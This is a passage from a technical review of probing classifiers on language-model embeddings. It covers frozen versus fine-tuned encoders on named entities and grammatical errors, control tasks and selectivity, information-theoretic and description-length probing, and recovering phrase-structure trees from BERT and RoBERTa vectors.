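The standard deviation between training runs was about 0.2, so fine-tuning brought no clear gain. The gap between frozen and fine-tuned models was larger on other tasks. Fine-tuned BERT scored 6.7 points higher than frozen BERT at deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. With ELMo, the frozen version scored 3.2 points higher at deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

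"Frozen" here means training a stronger readout on the fixed vectors, whereas Liu and colleagues trained only a linear probe, which scored 82.71 with the same BERT-base. The stronger readout adds nearly ten points, and fine-tuning adds only 0.2 more. But a strong readout can also do much of the task by itself. The earlier system had already reached 91.38 without any contextual embeddings, so 91.7 from frozen ELMo is weak evidence about what ELMo's vectors contain.

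Either the encoder or a context layer above it apparently has to be trained on the task, but training both did not help. When Peters and colleagues fine-tuned ELMo with just a CRF, unfreezing one layer at a time, it scored 95.5 on the development set, the same as the frozen version with the LSTM. Adding the LSTM to the fine-tuned model lowered the score to 95.2. They recommend adding many task-specific weights to a frozen encoder and very few to a fine-tuned one.

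### Names in current language models

Larger and newer encoders have not made the small probe competitive on names. In *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (2024), Popovic and Färber trained probes on frozen causal models and scored between 83.68 and 85.14 on CoNLL 2003. GPT-2 XL did better than two models with several times as many parameters. Morand and colleagues added a name-type classifier to their mention probe, trained both on CoNLL 2003, and scored 84.8 with Llama 3.2 1B and 85.0 with Llama 3.1 8B. Their best frozen encoder was the much smaller RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, at 87.3.

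Being causal is a smaller handicap than the OpenAI transformer's score suggested. In *LLM2Vec* (2024), BehnamGhader and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen vectors to identify names, short phrases and parts of speech. Causal language models beat the bidirectional encoder baseline on all three tasks. Letting the causal models see later words usually made their vectors much worse, because the models had never trained that way. Further training to predict masked words fixed this and made the vectors better than the original causal ones.

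Fine-tuned language models do better still. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters to copy the input sentence with each name bracketed and labeled with its type. This also gets around the causal restriction, since the model has processed the whole sentence before it writes the first label. The paper used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. The vectors still change, so this counts as fine-tuning, not probing.

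| System on CoNLL 2003 | What the task trains | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on BERT-large, Liu and colleagues | Linear classifier | 84.44 |
| Frozen GPT-2 XL, *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* | Probes | 85.1 |
| Frozen RoBERTa-base, Morand and colleagues | Span probe and MLP | 87.3 |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt, quoted by Zhan and colleagues | Nothing | 90.91 |
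| Frozen BERT-base, Peters and colleagues | LSTM and CRF | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Zhan and colleagues | LoRA matrices | 93.85 |

Zhan and colleagues report that Llama beat every fine-tuned encoder in their comparison, the best of which scored 93.64. But Popovic and Färber cite 94.6 for a fine-tuned encoder, so language models have matched but not clearly surpassed encoders on this dataset. On GENIA, a set of biomedical texts where names can contain other names, the best language model was still four points behind the best encoder.

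The eight models averaged an F1 of 93.59 when they marked names with brackets in the sentence, but 61.62 when they had to give the character positions where each name starts and ends. The second format requires counting characters, which a model can do badly even if it has found the right names. So a low score on generated answers, like a low score from a linear probe, can reflect a poor readout.

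*Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of frozen against fine-tuned language models. One of its baselines trains only a classifier on top of the frozen *LLM2Vec* models. The paper's own method fine-tunes the model to generate the labels, with solved examples in the prompt, and did considerably better than the baselines across four labelling tasks, including CoNLL 2003. The two approaches also produce labels differently, so the whole difference can't be credited to fine-tuning.

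Differences of a point between high scores mean little, because the test labels themselves contain errors. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) describes a manual correction of the CoNLL 2003 test set that found 186 sentences (5.38%) with at least one wrong label. In one of them, "Japan" is correctly labelled as a location but "China" is wrongly labelled as a person.

### Errors in current language models

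Pretraining soon became the normal starting point for detecting grammatical errors. *Context is Key* (2019) added contextual embeddings to an existing error detector and raised its precision, recall and F0.5 on every dataset, especially on text unlike the essays it was trained on. *Multi-Head Multi-Layer Attention to Deep Language Representations for Grammatical Error Detection* (2019) used the First Certificate essays to fine-tune a detector built on pretrained representations, and also tested it on two other collections of corrected text.

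The 2025 and 2026 studies of errors discussed here use other data, so their scores are not directly comparable with those above. *M-GATE* (2026), which covers 30 languages, suggests that models still wrongly flag correct sentences even when they only have to detect whether a sentence contains an error, without locating or correcting it. At least two models in a test panel wrongly flagged 35% of the error-free sentences in the benchmark's non-live pool.

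A model's vectors may contain information even when the model answers a prompt poorly. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* found that probes on frozen vectors were better at judging whether sentences were grammatical than the probabilities the model gave those sentences. This held for matched pairs of sentences and for single sentences from three English test sets, with the middle layers generally best. However, judging a whole sentence is easier than finding the wrong word in it.

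Fine-tuning can even lower a probe's score on error detection while improving the model's performance on its own task. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) studied translation models fine-tuned on text with errors. Probes could still detect errors in the encoder's lower layers. In the upper layers, the vector of a wrong word moved close to that of the correct form, so the probes found errors less often. This helps translation, which depends on the intended word, but an error detector built on those layers would do worse.

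## Does a larger probe read the embeddings or learn the task?

Liu and colleagues took the MLP's gains on names and grammatical errors as evidence that the linear probe was too weak to extract information already in ELMo's vectors. But an MLP is also much better at learning a task from its training labels. A linear probe on ELMo's 1,024 numbers needs about 46,000 weights to choose between 45 part-of-speech tags, and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units needs about 1.07 million. With that many weights, a classifier might recognise each word from its vector and memorise the word's label, which would make its score weaker evidence about the encoder.

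### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang measured this kind of memorisation with control tasks, which have random labels that a probe can still learn. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, following the frequencies of the real tags. Every occurrence of the word then has that tag, so if "run" gets the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective in both "a long run" and "they run". ELMo's pretraining cannot have encoded these labels. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word from its vector and applying the label it learned for that word in training. It can only guess the labels of words that never occurred in training, so even perfect memorisation scores a little below 100.

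In Hewitt and Liang's dependency task, a probe has to pick each word's head from the words in the sentence. For the control version, they randomly gave each word type one of three rules: its head is always the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word.

Selectivity, the measure that Li and Subramani later adopted, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for the first contextual layer of ELMo on the Penn Treebank's development section, with 1,000 hidden units in each layer of the MLPs. For dependency edges, a bilinear probe replaces the linear one.

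| Probe | Part of speech: real / random | Selectivity | Dependency edges: real / random | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 / 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 / 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 / 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The running text of the paper gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7. In the paper's own table, that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the input during training.)

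On part of speech, a hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones, so the small gain could easily come from memorisation. The dependency result is harder to interpret, because the one-layer MLP beats the bilinear probe by 3.3 points at finding true heads but by even more at finding random ones. Hewitt and Liang still think some of the gain is real, because after they chose settings that favour selectivity, MLPs with two hidden layers stayed ahead of the bilinear probe (92.8 against 91.0).

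### Equal accuracy, different selectivity

Two probes can have the same accuracy but different selectivity. Suppose, for example, that an encoder gives each word two numbers. The first is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and the second differs between words of the same class.

| Word | Vector | Real label | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | noun | noun |
| cat | (1, 2) | noun | verb |
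| tree | (1, 3) | noun | noun |
| runs | (−1, 1) | verb | verb |
| sleeps | (−1, 2) | verb | noun |
| falls | (−1, 3) | verb | verb |

A linear probe gets every real label right by using the first number. On the random labels, it can get at most four of the six words right because its boundary is a straight line. The line can divide "dog", "cat" and "tree" in only one place, so the probe cannot give "cat" one label and "dog" and "tree" the other. The same is true of "sleeps" and its neighbours. An MLP can get all six right because its boundary can bend.

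If the words are equally common, both probes score 100% on the real task, but the linear probe's selectivity is 33 and the MLP's is 0. The MLP would have scored 100% even if the numbers had only distinguished the six words from one another, in no particular order. Its score is therefore weak evidence that the encoder separates nouns from verbs, although the encoder does separate them in this case.

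### What selectivity can and cannot detect

MLPs can be made more selective. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer MLP still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, while its accuracy on random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights could also help. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes, mostly did not help.

Li and Subramani found that linear probes are still more selective on average than small MLPs in newer models, for both inflection and dictionary words. The MLPs were more accurate on dictionary words, but the extra accuracy seems to come partly from memorisation.

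Control tasks of this kind detect only memorisation by word type. An MLP can also combine facts that the encoder represents separately. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suggest that the MLP separately detected signs of plurality and signs of being a name, then combined them. However, the MLP was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns in front of another noun.

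This matters for the results on names and errors, which Liu and colleagues published before control tasks existed. Memorising words should help little with grammatical errors, since "went" is correct in most sentences and wrong in a few. The MLP's 18-point gain there probably comes mostly from extracting or combining information about the context. But "Chicago" is nearly always a location, so some of the MLP's four-point gain on names could come from remembering such words.

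A control task should also allow the same shortcut as the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The study therefore assigns random labels by position instead of by word, and a second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers reported in the main text beat the shuffled version.

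*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels guarantee that the probe alone does the learning. If they did, the probe should learn them equally well from any representation. In the study, a prompt-based probe learned 74.48% of random part-of-speech tags, which made it the least selective probe, although the other experiments suggested it was the most selective.

### An embedding cannot hold more than its sentence

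Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that reading a label off the embeddings is no different from learning the task.

Their argument uses information theory. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about a label T, in bits. The mutual information between the label and a vector R is the amount by which knowing R reduces that uncertainty:

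I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly, because that would require the true probability of each label given each vector. A probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T|R), is never below it, since no probe can predict better than the true probabilities. So

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

A better probe gives a tighter lower bound on how much information the vectors contain, so researchers who want to measure that information should use the best probe they can train, however large. Pimentel and colleagues also object that the ideal model for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, so selecting probes by selectivity favours those that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

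But the same reasoning undermines the aim. The encoder computes R from the sentence S and has no other source of information about this particular label. By a standard result called the data-processing inequality, computation cannot add information, so

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S)

If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors contain as much information about syntax as the sentence does, because one could recover the sentence from them. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences share vectors, because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. They assume this even for the vector of a single word, which in principle would then determine the whole sentence. Under this assumption, an encoder that gave every sentence a unique number would contain exactly as much information about syntax as BERT.

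Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the assumption for causal models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. With random starting weights and ordinary gradient training, two different texts almost surely give different vectors at their last word. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six language models. A causal model processes text from left to right, so the vector at a word identifies only the text up to that word.

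This sharpens the distinction between information that is missing and information that is hard to extract. A causal model's vector lacks whatever depends on later words, as with the OpenAI transformer's supertags. When a probe on BERT fails, the information is there in principle, but possibly in a form that no practical probe can use. Even recovering the words takes work, because the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues describe needs the vectors at every position and tries candidate words one at a time until one reproduces the vector.

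On this view, an MLP that beats a linear probe only gives a better estimate of the mutual information, which the linear probe underestimated. A readout that also uses other words' vectors cannot add information in a bidirectional encoder either, because one vector already determines the sentence. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish between Liu and colleagues' explanations for the failure on conjuncts. Probing can still measure how easily a label can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers define this ease of extraction rigorously, but do not attempt it themselves.

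Their own experiments show why a definition is needed. They compared multilingual BERT with static fastText vectors in eleven languages, training 50 MLPs for each measurement and keeping the best. For English parts of speech, the labels have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. In six of the eleven languages, BERT appeared to contain the same amount of information as fastText or slightly less. In theory it cannot contain less, because BERT's vector determines the word and so also its fastText vector. The probes had failed to extract everything from a limited training set. On naming dependency links, BERT did better in every language, with the largest gain, 12%, in English.

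### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by the length of a message. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the trained probe, a label to which it assigns probability p would take −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 1 bit when p is 0.5. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must also encode it, and a probe that merely memorises the labels takes many bits to encode.

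There are two ways to calculate the length. The variational code charges for the weights directly:

L = KL(β ∥ α) − E_β [ Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a vector, yᵢ its label and θ the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution α for the weights, and training produces a distribution β. The KL term is the number of bits needed to describe β to someone who knows α. It is small if most weights can be specified imprecisely. The other term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels.

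The online code sends no weights. Alice sends a first small block of labels without any probe, both train the same probe on it, she uses that probe to send the next block, and so on:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ (labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, which makes its total code longer.

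They reran Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with the two-layer MLP. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-independent layer.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / random | Variational code, kilobits: real / random | Online code, kilobits: real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the MLP is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take 64% to 75% more bits to send. The variational method also removes unneeded units during training. At layer 1, it left 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Code length is also more stable than accuracy. Layer 1 always had a shorter code than layer 2, but which of the two had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed.

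Description length can also detect the effect of pretraining, which mutual information cannot. In a separate experiment, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. The description length for labelling constituents from the first contextual layer was 877 kilobits with the random weights and 603 with the trained ones.

By this standard, an MLP is a better readout than a linear probe if it saves more bits on the labels than its extra weights add. The same test applies to a readout that uses other words' vectors. The code should be short if a simple combination of two or three vectors recovers the label, and long if the readout has to learn to parse. Voita and Titov compared only MLPs, so the description length of Liu and colleagues' LSTM is unknown.

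### Usable and conditional information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, answer Pimentel and colleagues by restricting what the probe may do. They point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, though only the plain text is of any use to a reader without the key. They build on a theory by Xu and colleagues, in which one first chooses a family V of permitted functions, for instance all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y is then the lowest that any function f in the family can reach:

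H_V(Y|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[R](Y)]

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

Usable information, or V-information, measures how much a representation helps probes from a family V predict a label. If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase it, just as decrypting a message makes its contents easier to use, so the data-processing inequality no longer applies. BERT's embeddings can therefore contain more usable information about syntax than the input sentence.

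An MLP that beats a linear probe shows that the vectors contain information that functions of its kind can use and linear functions can't. Each score is right for its own family of functions, so the claim that "the embedding encodes names" is incomplete without naming the family. This doesn't settle which family is the right one, and Hewitt and colleagues say that researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory.

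Conditional probing measures what a representation adds to a baseline B, such as the word's static vector:

I_V(R→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R)

Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on B joined to R and another on B joined to a vector of zeros, then subtract the second score from the first. They used this to settle a question about ELMo's layers from the earlier control-task study, where the linear probe was more accurate on the first contextual layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because word identity, which helps with tagging, is easier to read there.

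With linear probes and the usual comparison, the first layer had 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the context-independent layer, and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap between the two layers was information about the word on its own, which the static vector already provides. In RoBERTa too, part-of-speech information from context lasts into deeper layers than the usual comparison suggests. So when a probe's accuracy falls in the upper layers, the encoder may be losing more information about the word itself than about its context. For names, conditioning on the static vector made no difference in RoBERTa.

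Conditional probing would also suit probes that take other words' vectors as input, although Hewitt and colleagues did not use it this way. The word's own vector would be the baseline and its neighbours' vectors would be R. If linear probes improved when given the neighbours' vectors, those vectors would contain linearly readable information that the word's own vector lacks. If only an LSTM improved, it might have computed the answer itself.

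### Predicting the embedding from linguistic features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, avoid the problem of a powerful classifier by reversing the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression, with a penalty on large weights, that predicts the encoder's vector from a list of known features. They score it by unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the regression fails to predict:

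UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the sum of squared errors, SS_tot is the total variation around the mean, and R² is the usual measure of fit. They then remove one group of features and refit the regression. The rise in UV shows what that group contributes beyond the others. In an ordinary probe, by contrast, a part-of-speech score may largely reflect word identity, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

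For BERT, the lexical features were a 100-dimensional fastText vector for each word, and the syntactic features included the word's part of speech, dependency label, depth in the tree and position in the sentence. Removing either group raised the unexplained variance, and removing the lexical features raised it more. RoBERTa and ModernBERT gave similar results. Shen and colleagues conclude that a probe's success on syntax is not entirely a by-product of word identity.

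The conclusion is plausible, but the lexical features represent word identity poorly. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from these fastText vectors with only 62.8% accuracy, whereas giving each English word its most frequent tag yields about 92% on standard data. The syntactic features may therefore contribute partly by adding information about the word itself that the regression could not get from fastText. The ranking of the two groups is also uncertain because a larger group of features has an advantage, much as a larger classifier does in ordinary probing. In a speech model, cutting the lexical vector from 100 dimensions to 10 left only about 29% of its contribution.

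A property can be easy to extract from a model's vectors while accounting for almost none of the variation in them. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a speech model to identify speakers, and an ordinary linear probe could still recognise speech sounds from its top layers well above chance. But an encoding probe, which works in the other direction and predicts the vectors from features, did almost as well on those layers without the phonetic features.

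An MLP could outperform a linear probe whether a contribution of this kind is large or small. The encoding probe doesn't show how easy a label is to extract, and because it is a linear regression, it can miss non-linear relationships between features and vectors. Shen and colleagues' version predicts each vector only from features of its own word and sentence, so whatever BERT encodes about which particular words are nearby remains unexplained. Adding the neighbouring words' features could extend the probe to cover this information.

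## Phrase structure: from the label above a word to the whole tree

Researchers have trained probes to predict either a single constituent label above a word in a phrase-structure tree or the whole tree. On both tasks, linear probes on frozen contextual embeddings do far better than probes on static vectors but fall well short of the best models. Adding a task-trained context layer closes most of the gap, but it can learn a good deal of syntax even when the vectors contain none.

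### The labels above a word

In the ancestor tagging tasks of Liu and colleagues, a probe predicts the constituent one, two or three levels above a word in its Penn Treebank tree. These are the word's parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. A word with too few constituents above it gets the label "None", which the probe must also predict. For "The dog chased a cat", the labels are:

| Word | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
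|---|---|---|---|
| The | NP | S | None |
| dog | NP | S | None |
| chased | VP | S | None |
| a | NP | VP | S |
| cat | NP | VP | S |

The third level is hard partly because it can depend on words farther away. In "She said the dog chased a cat", the great-grandparent of "dog" is SBAR, the treebank's label for a subordinate clause, although "the dog chased a cat" is the same as before.

The table gives the linear probe's accuracy with the best layer of each encoder.

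| Frozen vectors | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.77 | 54.01 | 41.21 |
| OpenAI transformer | 91.00 | 72.66 | 64.01 |
| ELMo | 95.56 | 81.61 | 67.50 |
| BERT-large | 96.10 | 82.78 | 67.90 |

BERT improves on ELMo by only 0.4 points at the third level, compared with 17 points on grammatical errors. The causal OpenAI transformer trails ELMo by nine points at the second level but by only 3.5 at the third. This may be because a constituent so far above a word often begins several words earlier, so the words to the left are enough to identify it. A word's position also seems to help. Before their first layer, BERT and the OpenAI transformer add each word's position in the sentence to its vector, and probes on these vectors score about 46% at the third level. Probes on ELMo's vectors, which contain no position at that stage, score 41.57%, about the same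 as probes on GloVe's.

Liu and colleagues also trained the larger readouts on ELMo to predict great-grandparent labels. The MLP reached 78.80%, the one-way LSTM 84.96%, and the large model with a two-way LSTM and an MLP 90.38%. Since the LSTM beat an MLP of nearly the same size by six points, they conclude that ELMo's vectors lack the information needed for this task but that a context layer can learn it.

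This is only part of the explanation, because the MLP alone closes almost two thirds of the gap between the linear probe and the LSTM. Memorising word types is unlikely to account for much of the MLP's gain, since a word's great-grandparent changes from sentence to sentence. Some of the information was therefore probably in the word's own vector, in a form the linear probe could not use.

### One label per word for a whole tree

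Ancestor tagging covers only three levels of the tree. Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues (2020), in *Parsing as Pretraining*, tested whether the same kind of simple classifier could produce complete trees. They used an encoding that Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares had devised in 2018, in which each word's label has three parts:

- the number of constituents that the word shares with the next word, given as the change from the previous number
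- the name of the lowest constituent that the two words share
- the name of any constituent that consists of this word alone

The third part is empty for every word in "The dog chased a cat". The other two parts are as follows.

| Word | Constituents shared with the next word | Number | Change | Lowest shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | S, NP | 2 | +2 | NP |
| dog | S | 1 | −1 | S |
| chased | S, VP | 2 | +1 | VP |
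| a | S, VP, NP | 3 | +1 | NP |

The last word, "cat", has no next word to compare with. We can rebuild the tree from left to right. "The" and "dog" share two constituents, and the lower one is an NP. "Dog" and "chased" share only one, so the NP must end after "dog". "Chased" and "a" share a VP inside S, and "a" and "cat" share another NP inside that VP. The third part of the label is needed for sentences such as "She slept", where "She" is a noun phrase by itself, which comparing neighbouring words would not reveal.

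Predicted labels are sometimes inconsistent. If a probe gave "dog" a change of 0 instead of −1, then "The", "dog" and "chased" would all seem to belong to one constituent, which would be an NP according to the label of "The" but an S according to the label of "dog". Vilares and colleagues keep the first name in such conflicts, and they delete any level that ends up without a name. The wrong change would also put all the later words one level too deep, so a single wrong label can cause errors in several constituents.

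The classifier is a single softmax layer on each word's vector. It uses no parsing algorithm and takes no part-of-speech tags as input. The score is bracketing F1, which counts a predicted constituent as correct if its first word, last word and name all match a constituent in the true tree.

### Random vectors with a context layer

Vilares and colleagues trained this linear classifier on frozen vectors and on vectors that they adjusted during training. They then repeated both experiments with two BiLSTM layers (LSTMs that run in both directions) between the vectors and the classifier. These are some of the F1 scores on the Penn Treebank test set:

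| Vectors | Linear, frozen | Linear, fine-tuned | BiLSTM, frozen | BiLSTM, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.9 | 42.8 | 80.7 | 88.0 |
| GloVe | 37.9 | 42.9 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| ELMo | 69.7 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| BERT-base | 78.2 | 93.5 | 92.2 | 93.7 |

(For ELMo, "fine-tuned" means only that training adjusted the weights for mixing its layers. The language model itself stayed frozen.)

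The best parsers at the time scored 95.8. The frozen linear probe on BERT was 17.6 points behind, and the fine-tuned version was 2.3 points behind. Adding a BiLSTM to frozen BERT gave most of the gain from fine-tuning. Once BERT was fine-tuned, the BiLSTM added only 0.2 points, much as the extra context layer did not improve fine-tuned ELMo at recognizing names.

As a control, Vilares and colleagues gave each word in the vocabulary a vector of 300 random numbers, which identifies the word but contains no information about its grammar. With a BiLSTM on top, these vectors scored 80.7, higher than the linear probe on frozen BERT. The BiLSTM must have learned the syntax from the treebank's labelled sentences, because the vectors contained none.

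A score of 92.2 with frozen BERT and a BiLSTM is weak evidence that BERT's vectors contain the trees, because the same BiLSTM reached 89.2 on GloVe's vectors, where a linear probe scored only 37.9. BERT's advantage over GloVe is 40 points with the linear probe and three with the BiLSTM. Vilares and colleagues point out that a task-specific layer can hide how poorly the vectors below it encode syntax.

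Liu and colleagues' result for great-grandparents supports their view that a context layer can supply information the vectors lack. Given the control, however, such a layer might have done well whatever the vectors contained, so its success does not establish that the information was missing.

For dependency trees, Vilares and colleagues used a similar encoding. Each word's label gives the part of speech of its head, the head's place among nearby words of that kind, and the name of the link. In "The dog chased a cat", the label of "cat" would specify the first verb to the left, with the link "object". The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which both the head and the name of the link are right. On the English Web Treebank, these were the scores:

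| System | Labelled attachment score |
|---|---|
| Random vectors, BiLSTM | 56.5 |
| Frozen BERT, linear | 63.0 |
| Frozen BERT, BiLSTM | 75.7 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, linear | 78.8 |
| Best earlier system, an ensemble that used ELMo | 84.6 |

On this treebank, the BiLSTM on random vectors does worse than the linear probe on frozen BERT. One likely reason is that the treebank has only about a third as many training sentences as the Penn Treebank, so the BiLSTM had less data to learn syntax from. How much a context layer can learn by itself depends on the amount of labelled data.

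Vilares and colleagues suspect that ELMo and BERT represent phrases better than dependencies. But the results for the two kinds of tree are only roughly comparable, because the texts differ and because a program split the text into words in the dependency experiment, and its mistakes lowered every system's score.

### Reading a tree from two neighbouring vectors

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about frozen vectors, arguing that linear classifiers can recover full constituency trees from them. They adapted the encoding of Vilares and colleagues and trained a separate linear classifier for each of the three parts of the label. Each classifier took as input the concatenated vectors of a word and the next word.

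The classifiers reached an F1 of 82.6 with RoBERTa and about 80.5 with both BERT and XLNet, another pretrained transformer. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they reached 79.9. The baseline, a copy of BERT with its original input vectors but random weights in all its layers, reached 51.4. Pretraining the layers therefore adds about 30 points.

A probe with an F1 of 82.6 is almost four times as far from a perfect score as a good parser, so "linearly separable" is too strong if it means a linear classifier can recover the trees exactly. A small part of the shortfall comes from the labels, which cannot represent some trees in which one constituent contains only one other constituent.

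With BERT, Arps and colleagues scored 2.2 points higher than Vilares and colleagues did with their linear probe. Several differences besides the second vector could explain this:

- **Layers.** Vilares and colleagues used BERT's last layer, and Arps and colleagues joined the vectors from every third layer. The last layer is a poor choice for syntax. In Liu and colleagues' results, BERT-base's accuracy on great-grandparents is 66.66% at layer 8 and 62.87% at layer 12.
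- **Data.** Vilares and colleagues reported scores on the test set, and Arps and colleagues on a development set.
- **Punctuation.** Arps and colleagues removed it from the trees before training, which shortens the sentences and changes which words are neighbours.

The second word's vector may add very little here because a bidirectional encoder can already include information about the next word in the first word's vector.

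In another experiment, Arps and colleagues seem to show a much larger benefit from using two vectors. The task was to name the lowest constituent that contains two given words, which need not be neighbours. In the example sentence, this is S for "dog" and "cat" and VP for "chased" and "cat". With RoBERTa, a linear classifier was right 84.4% of the time using both vectors, 66.5% using only the left word's vector and 40.8% using only the right word's. The left word's vector is more useful because English trees mostly branch to the right, so the shared constituent is usually closer to the left word. For example, "chased" is directly under the VP it shares with "cat", while "cat" is two levels below it.

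However, a classifier given only one vector also has no information about which other word is in the pair. "The" shares an NP with "dog" but only S with "chased", so no classifier could answer correctly for both pairs from the vector of "The" alone. Much of the 18-point gain from the second vector may come from identifying the pair, so the gain doesn't show that the syntax is spread over two vectors.

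How the two vectors are combined also matters. Averaging them gave 63.9%, worse than using the left vector alone, probably because averaging discards the order of the words. Memorisation does not plausibly explain the 84.4%, since a probe trained on random labels for word pairs reached only about 24.5%.

### Trees for nonsense sentences

A probe might succeed on syntax by relying on meaning. For instance, a verb and a noun that often occur together are likely to belong to the same phrase. To test this, Arps and colleagues replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the treebank with other words from it, leaving the trees unchanged. Each replacement had the same part of speech as the original word and the same types of links to its head and dependents. One sentence about a company chairman became "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls, a Dutch snaking group".

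| Training data | Test data | RoBERTa | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 82.6 | 51.4 |
| Two thirds replaced | Original | 78.3 | 48.0 |
| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 72.8 | 44.7 |

When both the training and the test sentences were mostly nonsense, the probe on RoBERTa lost about ten points but still scored 28 points above the baseline. The probe can't have depended mainly on plausible combinations of words, because these sentences have few of them.

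The ten-point drop is harder to interpret. Arps and colleagues suggest that the probe may still rely partly on meaning, or that some of the altered sentences are ungrammatical (one contains "did rejected"). RoBERTa's pretraining data also presumably contained very little text like this, so its vectors may be less reliable for such sentences, whatever they encode about syntax.

The trees also depend on the encoder. Arps and colleagues found an F1 of 81.8 between the trees from RoBERTa and those from XLNet, about as much agreement as either had with the correct trees. Two probes trained separately on RoBERTa agreed at 96.3, so the differences come mostly from the encoders, not from chance in training the probes. Arps and colleagues suggest that a parser might do better with both sets of vectors.

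### Why a parser adds layers above BERT

A standard parser from the same period differs from these probes both in its readout and in how it chooses a tree. Kitaev, Cao and Klein (2018), in *Multilingual Constituency Parsing with Self-Attention and Pre-Training*, built a parser that gives a score to every possible span of words with every possible label. The score of a tree T is the sum of the scores of its constituents:

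s(T) = Σ s(i, j, l)

Here i and j are the start and end of a constituent and l is its label. To score a span, the parser subtracts the vector at one end from the vector at the other and feeds the difference to an MLP. A search algorithm then finds the valid tree with the highest total score. Such a parser cannot produce labels that contradict each other, unlike the word-by-word classifiers, whose output needs repair.

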